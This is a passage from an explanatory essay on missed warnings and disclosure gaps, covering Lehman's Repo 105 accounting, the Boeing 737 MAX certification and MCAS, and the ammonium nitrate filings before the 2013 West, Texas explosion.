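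| Quarter ending | Repo 105 and 108 trades | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, wrote in its papers that anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 was usually material. The trades moved it by 1.7 to 1.9.

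The trades had much less effect on the trend, though. From November to May the reported ratio fell by 4.0, and without them it would have fallen by 3.9. Lehman was reducing its leverage, but from a higher level than it reported, so the trades alone cannot explain why its lenders withdrew in September.

The evidence on motive is strong because most of it dates from before the collapse. Lehman could have borrowed the same cash more cheaply through ordinary repos, with the same securities and largely the same lenders. In April 2008, Bart McDade, who soon became Lehman's president, wrote that Repo 105 was "another drug we r on". In May, ten days before the quarter ended, a trader in Europe reported that "anything that moves is getting 105'd". Lehman also exceeded its internal $25 billion cap on quarter-end use by about $25 billion in each of the first two quarters of 2008.

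To record a sale, Lehman wanted a lawyer's letter confirming that ownership of the securities passed to the other side. It could not find an American law firm that would write one under US law. The London firm Linklaters wrote one under English law for Lehman's European subsidiary, so American parts of the group sent their bonds to London for the trades.

Lehman stated in its accounts that it treated repos as loans, but it never mentioned the exception. Martin Kelly, its former global financial controller, told Valukas that a careful reader of the quarterly and annual reports could not have discovered the trades. He also said he had warned two successive finance chiefs that the trades had no substance and could damage the firm's reputation if they became public. One of the two, Erin Callan, told analysts in March 2008 that Lehman was trying to give them "a great amount of transparency on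 the balance sheet".

Valukas did not decide whether the trades complied with FAS 140, because he thought Lehman should have disclosed them either way. Securities rules also require managers to discuss known commitments that are likely to have a material effect. That requirement probably covered Lehman's agreement to pay back tens of billions of dollars within days, even if the accounting standard did not.

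In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division, wrote to managers alleging improprieties in the accounts. When Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, looked into the letter in June, Lee said that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. The auditors met the audit committee of Lehman's board the next day and did not pass this on.

Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, already knew about the accounting policy and was comfortable with it. Valukas found a colorable claim of malpractice against the firm, which means there was enough evidence to bring a lawsuit but no finding of guilt. He also found colorable claims against Lehman's chief executive and three former finance chiefs. Ernst & Young stood by its audit.

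Lehman's board, the rating agencies and government regulators all told Valukas that they had not known about the trades and would have wanted to. The regulators had not learned of them from Lehman's public filings or from the information it gave them confidentially.

### What an outsider could still see

David Einhorn, who ran the hedge fund Greenlight Capital, was criticising Lehman long before any of this came out. The media usually date his warning to May 2008, but Stansberry Research carries an account by the organiser of an investment conference, who kept the slides from Einhorn's talk there on 29 November 2007. Notes on the talk in a blog, The Hackensack (2008), list its main points. Lehman had large mortgage holdings but had taken no write-downs, and its quarterly filing showed no significant loss on "Level 3" assets, which have no market price and are valued with a firm's own models.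 Analysts still expected a profit of $7.75 a share for 2008.

The following May, Einhorn (2008), in *Response to e-mail*, asked Callan how an $875 million loss on Level 3 assets in Lehman's earnings call had become a $228 million gain in the quarterly filing three weeks later. He also asked how Level 3 shares had gained $722 million in a quarter when the American stock market fell 10%. Lehman had written down $36 billion of commercial mortgages by less than 3%. The day before he sent these questions, Callan had written that Einhorn had been disingenuous and would "cherry pick" from an earlier telephone call. Einhorn put his case to more than 1,000 people at a New York conference on 21 May, and Lehman's shares fell 13% in three days, as Boyd (2008) reported in *Writedown bug could bite Lehman*.

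Einhorn had bet against the shares before he spoke, as James Chanos had with Enron. He stood to gain from a fall, which is a reason to check his arithmetic, but he had also put money behind his view. He began the May speech by complaining about how little reward there is for such criticism. The opening, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *David Einhorn At 2008 Sohn Conference On "Accounting Ingenuity"*, describes the legal costs and personal toll that followed his criticism of another company six years earlier. Few outsiders will volunteer to point out a warning under those conditions.

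Einhorn's warning was on record and specific about the value of Lehman's assets, but it did not concern Repo 105. None of his questions to Callan were about repos, and an internal message from the evening of the speech, *Lehman comments by Einhorn* (2008), recorded that he had not discussed Lehman's liquidity, its ability to keep borrowing. The firm finally collapsed because lenders, doubting its assets, refused to keep lending.

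An internal Lehman document from February 2007 supports Einhorn. It warned that selling large commercial mortgage positions and subprime loans before the quarter ended would mean large losses, and proposed more Repo 105 trades instead. This suggests that Lehman used the trades partly to avoid sales that would have exposed the prices he doubted.

It is harder to tell whether Lehman stood out. Einhorn thought it did, and told Callan that most of her peers had taken their write-downs, but he also accused financial firms in general of misusing the same accounting rules. As with Enron, nobody has counted the similar accusations that short sellers made against sound companies.

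Lehman went bankrupt nine and a half months after the first talk and almost seventeen weeks after the second, which left enough time to act. In June it reported its first quarterly loss as a public company, and on 1 July a radio report, Michigan Public's *A Hedge Fund Manager's Crusade To Expose Losses* (2008), said Einhorn had been right. A careful reader of Lehman's filings in the spring of 2008 could have concluded that its assets were probably worth less than it claimed, but could not have discovered that $50 billion of debt was missing.

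### What changed and what persists

The FASB issued FAS 166 and FAS 167 in June 2009, effective for financial years beginning after 15 November 2009. FAS 166 made it harder to record a transfer of assets as a sale. FAS 167 replaced the expected-loss calculation with a judgment about control and exposure. A firm must now consolidate a vehicle if it directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or gains from it. A bank that runs a conduit and guarantees its paper meets both conditions, even if it sells $10 million of notes. Repo 105 had relied on the part of the sale test about having enough cash to buy replacement assets, and the FASB dropped that part in 2011.

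Banks can still shrink their balance sheets for the reporting date without any disguised sale. They let ordinary repos lapse just before the quarter ends and start them again afterwards, which supervisors call window dressing. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research estimated that foreign banks' borrowing in one large American repo market fell by about $170 billion each quarter-end. Many of those banks reported their leverage for the last day of the quarter, whereas large American banks had to report daily averages.

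Reporting averages makes the trick much less useful. If the invented bank above keeps its $40 billion off the balance sheet for 10 days of a 90-day quarter, its average leverage is about 19.8, compared with 18 on the last day. In March 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed that the largest banks use averages over the year instead of year-end figures for the measures of size and complexity that determine their extra capital requirements.

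None of this applies to companies that do not have to publish accounts. First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025. Besides its ordinary loans, it had raised billions of dollars by selling customers' unpaid invoices and by borrowing through separate vehicles, and its new managers began investigating whether it had used the same invoices more than once. Because First Brands was privately owned, it did not have to publish annual or quarterly reports. Its loan contracts entitled its lenders to see accounts in confidence, and in August 2025 some of them asked for an independent review of its earnings before they would refinance its loans.

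## The 737 MAX: certification documents and pilot reports

An aviation regulator has far more power than the lenders to First Brands had, because no manufacturer may deliver an airliner until the regulator approves the design. In January 2012 Boeing applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling jet, and the FAA granted the certificate in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board.

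Before the first crash, the FAA relied on documents that left out or played down things Boeing knew. After that crash, the FAA knew much more and had 132 days to act before the second.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. When the nose was already high, engine thrust pushed it higher still, which could lead to a stall, a loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like older 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In the version that was flying in 2018, it worked roughly like this:

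1. A vane on the side of the nose measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If the angle is too high, the wing flaps are up and the autopilot is off, the flight computer tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and the nose goes down.
3. If the pilot uses the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, the software waits five seconds. If the vane still shows a high angle, it pushes the nose down again.
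4. To stop this for good, the pilots flip two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and then adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

The aircraft has two vanes, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight, so one bad vane could set it off.

Vanes go bad fairly often because birds and jetways hit them. In an FAA database of equipment faults, CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair or adjustment. On older aircraft, the usual result was a false alarm in the cockpit. The FAA had reports about the right part, but nobody could tell from them that a faulty vane could make the tail move on one new model.

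### What Boeing had to show the FAA

A manufacturer submits certification plans, which list the tests and analyses it will use to show that the design meets the rules, and then submits the results. For each system that matters to safety, it also writes an assessment of what happens if the system fails. FAA guidance says that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, meaning an event likely to kill several people. If Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation as catastrophic, MCAS could therefore not have relied on a single vane.

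The FAA delegates most of this checking to authorised representatives, who are Boeing employees acting on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. It first kept the main safety analysis covering MCAS for its own engineers, but handed approval of it to Boeing in December 2016, three months before certification.

A separate FAA office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need to move from an older 737 to the new one. Boeing wanted a computer course with no simulator session. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required more.

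### What the FAA and the pilots were not told

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account and draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its conclusions about motive are harsher than those of other investigators. The dated emails and memos it reproduces are better evidence than its own characterizations of events.

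In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. An authorised representative, whose job was to look after the FAA's interests, agreed. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing's early briefings did present MCAS this way, and that FAA engineers therefore did not review it in more detail. The engineers wrote 88 issue papers about the MAX, and none dealt specifically with MCAS.

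Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee that its staff had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and airlines and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which called it new, but objects to how Boeing described the software. That objection is harder to prove than a complaint that Boeing disclosed nothing.

The original design could tilt the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's heads approved a version that worked at low speed and could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the certification plans and an early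 safety assessment still described the old version. The inspector general similarly found that Boeing had failed to submit the documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

Boeing's paperwork was incomplete, and the information it did contain went to the wrong people at the FAA. Courthouse News reported, from the inspector general's findings, that the agency's flight-test staff had heard about the change to MCAS but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. According to the international panel, information reached disconnected groups in fragments. The panel thought that engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, which would probably have shown how the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's controls.

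About three hours after the leadership meeting of 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask that MCAS be removed from the pilots' manual and training material, saying it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That was roughly true of MCAS before its redesign. The FAA official, who had not heard of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew of it.

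That November, Forkner saw MCAS run at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. His lawyers later said he was describing a faulty simulator. In January 2017, he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the list of differences between the old and new aircraft.

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and respond within about four seconds. In November 2012 an engineer wrote to two test pilots about simulator trials of this response. One pilot, helped by a colleague, had reacted in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should give MCAS that rating, in case some airline pilots were just as slow. Boeing didn't, though it repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents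 between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone reported the result to the FAA.

One slow pilot in one simulator trial was important evidence against the FAA's guidance on reaction times, because the international panel could find no studies behind that guidance. Engineers could still reasonably have doubted that the result applied to pilots in general. Boeing's trials also left out the alarms that a faulty vane sets off at the same moment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had never examined the combined effect of those alarms on a crew.

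Every MAX was supposed to show an alert when its two vanes disagreed, but because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, a few months after the first deliveries, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later update. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The alert did not work on either of the aircraft that crashed.

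Boeing's own engineers had raised most of the important doubts. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim, another engineer asked what would happen if a sensor reading was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants at a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing says its experts expected pilots to manage the problem with familiar procedures.

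In most of these cases, no rule required Boeing to pass the doubts on. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS, and its unfinished draft listed gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the regulations. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves & Graves Statement*, the committee's two senior Republicans emphasised that the FAA had followed the certification process then in place, but the committee's majority staff concluded from the same fact that a process which passed this aircraft needs repair. Both sides are describing a failure at the second step of the warning chain, which is what the rule covers, as well as at the third.

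### From the first crash to the second

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2018 | MCAS pushes a Lion Air MAX's nose down on a flight to Jakarta, and the crew lands safely |
| 29 October | The same aircraft crashes into the Java Sea on its next flight, and all 189 people on board die |
| 6 and 7 November | Boeing sends airlines a bulletin, and the FAA issues an emergency directive; neither mentions MCAS |
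| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS in a message to airlines |
| November | Pilots at US airlines send reports about the MAX to a NASA database |
| 3 December | FAA staff estimate how many more crashes to expect if the software stays as it is |
| 30 January 2019 | Boeing tells the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training material remain valid |
| 10 March | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes six minutes after take-off, and all 157 people on board die |
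| 12 March | American newspapers find the NASA reports; the FAA sees no reason yet to ground the aircraft |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the MAX, after every other aviation authority |

### The flight before

A mechanic in Denpasar, on Bali, had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left vane before the flight of 28 October. The replacement gave a false high reading, and MCAS began to push the nose down soon after take-off. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The crew flew on to Jakarta by hand.

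After landing, the captain recorded disagreeing airspeed readings, disagreeing altitude readings and a pressure-difference warning light in the maintenance log. He did not write that the stabiliser had moved by itself or that the crew had cut its power. In a separate electronic report to the airline, he mentioned the trim but thought the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction, an unsurprising mistake because his manual did not mention MCAS. The engineers in Jakarta cleaned and tested the parts that matched the symptoms in the log, then released the aircraft without checking the vane.

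The same vane and the same software had produced the same emergency the evening before, but the log left out the remedy, so the next crew did not learn it. The Indonesian investigators added that the inoperative alert also mattered, because a message that the vanes disagreed would have given the captain something to write down and the mechanics something to look for. Boeing's unreported software mistake, which had disabled the alert, therefore helped make the captain's report incomplete.

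### The FAA's directive and its estimate

The FAA's directive of 7 November required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If the stabiliser ran away, pilots were to follow the existing procedure and flip the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew flipped them, but the engines were still at take-off power and the plane was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the hand wheel. They seem to have switched the electric trim back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down for the fourth and last time.

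In December FAA staff had used the agency's standard method for assessing known faults to estimate that, without a software change, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate assumed roughly 4,800 aircraft flying for some 45 years. Only the FAA and Boeing knew the figure until a House hearing in December 2019. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the decision to keep the aircraft flying a roll of the dice.

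The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes covered the fleet's whole lifetime, but the agency was deciding whether to ground the aircraft for the few months Boeing needed to change the software. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 45 years each, that is 216,000 aircraft-years, or one crash for every 14,400. The fleet had at most 373 MAX 8s during the 97 days between the estimate and the second crash, which comes to about 100 aircraft-years. By this rough calculation, the FAA's figure implied a chance of less than 1% that another MAX would crash in that time. Officials who thought the danger was that low could defend waiting for the new software.

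The estimate's weak point was its assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the emergency correctly. By December 2018 two airline crews had faced a false MCAS activation, and one had survived, with a third pilot's help. Neither crew had seen the directive, so the two cases are not a fair test of the assumption, but they gave it very little support. If 10 crews in 100 failed, the same calculation would give a chance of about 7% in those 97 days. Boeing had still not shared its ten-second result from 2012, which bore directly on the assumption.

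### What the American pilots reported

On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, the Dallas Morning News reported that a federal database contained at least five complaints about the MAX 8, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) recounts. The database belongs to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics voluntarily send reports to ASRS about things that went wrong or nearly did. These reports aren't mandated disclosure, but they fill some of the same gaps. To encourage honesty, the FAA generally doesn't penalize an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA's analysts read the reports and can alert the FAA to a hazard. They remove the names of people and airlines, then add the reports to a public database, often months after the flight. Readers in March 2019 could see the month of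 each event but not the airline.

The newspaper described the complaints as being about the safety mechanism suspected in the Lion Air crash. Read one by one, they look different.

| Who reported | What happened | Connection with MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | The nose dropped just after the crew engaged the autopilot, and a "Don't sink" warning sounded | Unlikely, since MCAS works only with the autopilot off |
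| First officer | The nose dropped two to three seconds after the crew engaged the autopilot | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Captain | No incident; the manual left out MCAS, and the FAA's directive did not cure the fault | Direct |
| Captain | The automatic throttle did not go to its setting on take-off | None |
| First officer | The aircraft strayed from its altitude | None apparent |

In the first two cases the trouble ended when the crew disconnected the autopilot, as Kelleher (2019) reports from the Associated Press. An MCAS emergency would be different, because MCAS can act only when the autopilot is off. The captain in the first case thought an airspeed fluctuation was the most likely cause. SABC News' *US pilots reported problems with Boeing 737 MAX* quotes the second account, which describes the rest of the flight as uneventful.

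In the third and angriest report, the pilot called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient" and asked what else he did not know. He was right about the manual, but he wrote after Boeing had explained MCAS to airlines in its message of 10 November, so his report contained no facts that the FAA lacked.

The number of reports is uncertain. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram searched the same database and found three, which suggests that the count depended on the search terms and on what each journalist considered relevant. The first crash also prompted some of the reports. The captain in the first case explained that he and his co-pilot were reporting the drop because of "the concerns with the MAX 8 nose down stuff", so they might not have reported it a year earlier.

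Five reports are very few compared with the usual volume. ASRS receives about 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says several thousand of them describe aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA adds, these may be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. American and Southwest together flew 58 MAX 8s in a national fleet of roughly 7,000 airliners. If 4,000 altitude reports a year came evenly from that fleet, the 58 aircraft would produce about three a month. The comparison is crude, because private pilots file some of the reports and a sudden drop is more alarming than a missed altitude. Still, two reported drops in a month do not stand out. Near-collisions over Washington, by contrast, left thousands of records before the 2025 crash there.

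A better comparison would be between the rates of sudden nose drops per flight on the MAX and on older 737s, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Missed warning or thin signal?

The four tests from the section on hindsight give different answers for each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | On record | Specific | Distinguishable | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's 2012 test and the engineers' emails | Yes, inside Boeing | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, by years |
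| Lion Air log entry, 28 October 2018 | Yes | No, the trim is missing | No | Barely, a few hours |
| FAA estimate, 3 December 2018 | Yes, inside the FAA | Yes | Probably | Yes, by 97 days |
| Pilots' reports to ASRS, November 2018 | Yes | One of the five | No | Uncertain |

Those who consider the pilots' reports a missed warning can point out that experienced crews at well-run airlines wrote them. Two described a MAX pitching down soon after take-off, within weeks of a crash in which another MAX had done the same. An investigator could find that worrying without knowing the mechanism, and phoning the crews would have taken little effort. HeraldNet's *Pilots reported issues with new 737s, but are they relevant* noted that it was unclear whether the FAA or the airlines had acted on the reports.

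The other reading fits the details better. The two drops probably had a different cause, the complaint about the manual repeated what airlines already knew, and no count shows that the MAX was drawing more reports than other aircraft. If the Ethiopian flight had landed safely, few people would have looked up these reports. Someone reading them in February 2019 would have had reason to call the two crews but not to ground the fleet.

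The FAA's estimate, by contrast, concerned the right fault and went to people who could ground the aircraft. It passes the third test less clearly than the others, because the investigators did not publish the results the same method gives for ordinary faults. Even so, in December the FAA already had the warning that could have prevented the second crash, and more pilot reports would have added little to it.

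Hindsight bias is hardest to rule out in Boeing's own records. A large aircraft programme produces thousands of engineering questions, and the committee quotes the ones that turned out to matter. Nobody has counted the equally worried emails about parts of the MAX that never failed. The ten-second test is different because Boeing's staff kept copying it into the documents that defined MCAS, which suggests that they did not consider it trivial at the time.

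### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, and at the same time agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. The charge was based on what Boeing's technical pilots told the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which set pilot training, not on the unreported simulator test, which no rule had required Boeing to submit. As with Citigroup's $13 billion, Boeing's criminal exposure came much more from its statements than from information it withheld.

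Forkner was the only person to stand trial, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected that deal. In May 2025 the Justice Department offered another, which dropped the charge. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists its terms as a fine of $243.6 million, a further $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor approved the dismissal in November because he believed he had no power to refuse, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

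Dozens of families appealed, but a federal appeals court ruled against them on 31 March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families had supported the deal.

The families did win one ruling that bears on disclosure. To count as crime victims, they had to show that Boeing's deception directly caused the deaths. As their lawyer, Paul Cassell, describes it in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), they argued that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth about MCAS, the agency would have required pilot training that would have prevented both crashes. O'Connor accepted in 2022 that the families were victims. The argument is convincing for the Lion Air crew, who had never heard of MCAS. It is less certain for the Ethiopian crew, who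 had the FAA's instructions and followed the first part. Still, a simulator session might have shown them how hard the wheel is to turn at high speed.

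## Ammonium nitrate filings before the West, Texas explosion

The FAA had both the estimate of future MAX crashes and the power to ground the aircraft. In West, Texas, the report went to offices with little power over the hazard rather than to the agencies with more power.

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supplier in West, Texas. Volunteer firefighters went to put it out. About 20 minutes after the fire started, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

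Ammonium nitrate does not burn by itself, but it makes other fires fiercer, and it can explode if it gets hot in a confined space or mixes with fuel. West Fertilizer Company kept it in wooden bins inside a wooden building. The fullest account of the explosion is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The board investigates chemical accidents but, as The Texas Tribune (2016) noted, has no enforcement power.

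### The law and the form

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which created two duties, each with its own list of chemicals.

The planning duty covers 355 "extremely hazardous substances", including anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers use as fertiliser. Local emergency planning committees are made up of officials, emergency services, companies and residents. If a site holds more than a set amount of any of these substances, the local committee must write a response plan that names the site and describes evacuation routes, and review it every year.

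The inventory duty covers about 500,000 hazardous chemicals, mostly when a site holds 10,000 pounds or more. Owners report them each year, usually on a form called Tier II, which lists each chemical, the largest and average amounts on site (in ranges), and the storage method and location. They send the form to a state commission, the local committee and the fire department, and the public can ask to see the information.

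The recipients of a Tier II form have few duties. The fire department may inspect the site and demand the chemicals' exact locations but does not have to. The committee must plan only for sites with chemicals on the shorter list, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests planning for other sites too. Ammonium nitrate is only on the longer list, so a company could report any quantity of it without obliging anyone to plan for a fire.

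### What the company reported

The board obtained the company's Tier II forms for 2000 to 2012. Each year the company reported its ammonia to the fire department, the county committee and the state health department, but it listed ammonium nitrate only on the 2012 form.

The two main investigations give different quantities of ammonium nitrate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the form listed 270 tons. The board says the company reported 40 to 60 tons on site at the time of the explosion. Both could be right, because the form lists the largest amount held at any time in the previous year. The filing date is also unclear. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) puts it in 2012, but a form covering 2012 would have been due on 1 March 2013, less than seven weeks before the explosion.

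The company may have left the fertiliser out in earlier years because EPCRA exempts "fertilizer held for sale by a retailer to the ultimate customer" from the inventory, on the theory that shops hold small amounts briefly. The Act does not define "retailer". In a 2010 letter to a trade association, the EPA said that fertiliser a shop intends to blend must still go on the form. West Fertilizer blended fertiliser to order, so by that reading it should have reported.

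The county made a worse mistake with the same exemption when it left West Fertilizer out of its emergency plan, which was supposed to identify every regulated site. The committee believed that the exemption covered both chemicals, and said that the state had agreed. But the exemption applies only to the inventory, and the company's 34,000 pounds of ammonia were 68 times the amount that triggers planning. For at least 12 years, the committee had received ammonia forms from a site that its plan did not mention. The company could have corrected the error at the committee's meetings, but the board did not find its name on attendance lists covering more than 21 years.

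### What the firefighters and the town knew

The Tier II form reached the fire department. Some of the firefighters who responded knew ammonium nitrate was on site, but they did not expect it to explode. They were worried about the ammonia, which had leaked before and could drift into nearby homes. They had held drills for an ammonia leak, but the department had no plan for a fertiliser fire.

The firefighters' training would not have taught them much more. The Texas curriculum manual for hazardous materials mentioned ammonium nitrate twice in 349 pages and did not cover its explosion hazard. Investigators found copies of a standard emergency guidebook in the glove boxes of the damaged fire engines. It warned that ammonium nitrate may explode, and advised crews to fight a large fire from a distance and to withdraw from a massive one if they could not use unmanned hoses. It did not define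 "large" or "massive". Nobody knows whether anyone consulted it that evening.

Firefighters in Bryan, Texas, had faced a similar fire in July 2009. They learned that a welder had accidentally heated a bin of ammonium nitrate, and they decided to let the warehouse burn. More than 80,000 people left the area. The fertiliser never exploded, so the withdrawal saved no lives, but the same decision in West would probably have saved most of the responders. The board thinks the Bryan crew withdrew because they understood the chemical. Some of the West crew knew the building held ammonium nitrate but did not know it could explode.

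An earlier explosion, in 1988, killed six firefighters at a construction site in Kansas City, Missouri, where trailers held a blasting mixture made from ammonium nitrate. The dispatcher had mentioned explosives on the site but not what was in the trailers. The city's code did not require its engineer to tell the fire department about blasting permits, a gap the city closed immediately after the explosion.

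Town planners had even less reason to think about the fertiliser. When the company opened in 1962, it stood among open fields, and its fertiliser store was just outside the city limits. The city adopted its first zoning rules in 1967 and kept growing northwards. By 2013 a nursing home, schools, an apartment complex and a park stood within 600 feet of the plant. Residents knew that ammonia might leak but were not very concerned. In February 2013 the intermediate school evacuated its pupils for half an hour because of a fire at the plant. It turned out that the company was burning pallets and brush, and the school district asked for advance notice of future burns.

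### The other regimes

Several other sets of rules applied to the company or came close to it.

| Regime | Threshold | What the company filed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPCRA inventory (Tier II) | 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, with the retail exemption | Ammonium nitrate on the 2012 form only | No plan or drill for a fertiliser fire |
| EPA risk management plan | 10,000 pounds of ammonia; ammonium nitrate not covered | Ammonia registrations in 1999, 2006 and 2011 | Safety measures for ammonia only |
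| Homeland security screening (CFATS) | 2,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate in transport packaging | Nothing | The department did not know about the stock |
| OSHA storage rule | 1,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate | No report required | Citations after the explosion |
| OSHA process safety standard | 10,000 pounds of ammonia; ammonium nitrate not covered | No report required | Retail exemption applied |
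| Texas State Chemist | Any amount of ammonium nitrate | Registration required to store or sell it | Controls on sales |

The EPA's risk management rule requires companies to analyse possible accidents and plan how to prevent them. In 2006 the EPA cited West Fertilizer for failing to renew its registration, and the company hired an insurer to write a full plan for the ammonia. The board found no evidence that anyone shared this plan with the fire department or the county committee. The rule had never covered ammonium nitrate. In 2002 the board had recommended that the EPA extend the rule to chemicals that can react violently, but the EPA had not done so.

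The Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which were meant to keep dangerous chemicals from terrorists. The board says the company broke these standards by not reporting its ammonium nitrate. GAO is less definite, because the threshold for fertiliser counted only material in containers such as bulk bags and tank cars, and the department told GAO it did not know how the company had stored its stock. After the explosion, the department compared its records with the state's and wrote to 106 other Texas sites. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the reporting criteria.

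The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a rule on storing ammonium nitrate, and an inspector could have enforced much of it on the spot. After the explosion, OSHA cited the company for nine serious violations of this rule, including poor ventilation and a lack of fire-resistant construction. OSHA had last inspected the plant in 1985. The board found only 19 earlier citations under the rule nationwide, the latest in 1999. OSHA's stricter process safety standard covered ammonia but not ammonium nitrate, and OSHA exempted any business that earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users, such as farmers.

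OSHA officials told GAO that they would have trouble targeting ammonium nitrate sites because they did not know where they were. Texas had a list, but EPCRA does not require states to send their forms to federal agencies, a point the agencies stressed in their response to GAO's findings, according to PBS. GAO also had trouble getting the data. Officials in Missouri and Tennessee, which together used about 37% of the country's ammonium nitrate fertiliser, would answer only written requests about specific facilities, so GAO could not use those requests to find sites it did not already know about. A University of Texas database, built with EPA money, held forms from more than half the states for 2012. OSHA had helped to develop it but did not use it.

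Combining the lists would have helped, because each was incomplete. GAO found 189 Texas sites with ammonium nitrate across the state's Tier II forms, the state chemist's register and the homeland security reports. Only 17 appeared on all three, partly because the programmes had different criteria.

### Would a better reader have acted?

Some evidence suggests that a visit would have worked. The company's owners, who bought it in 2004, promptly corrected problems that regulators pointed out, including a missing air permit for ammonia. But those corrections mostly involved permits, plans and maintenance. Replacing wooden bins or installing sprinklers would have cost more, and OSHA's rule allowed wooden bins if the owner treated the wood.

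The Tier II form was a weak predictor of the explosion. It named the right chemical and was available at least a few weeks beforehand, but West did not stand out from other Texas sites. In December 2013, 104 sites in the state had at least 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate. The board looked at 40 Texas sites that stored it and found that 83% were within a quarter of a mile of a home.

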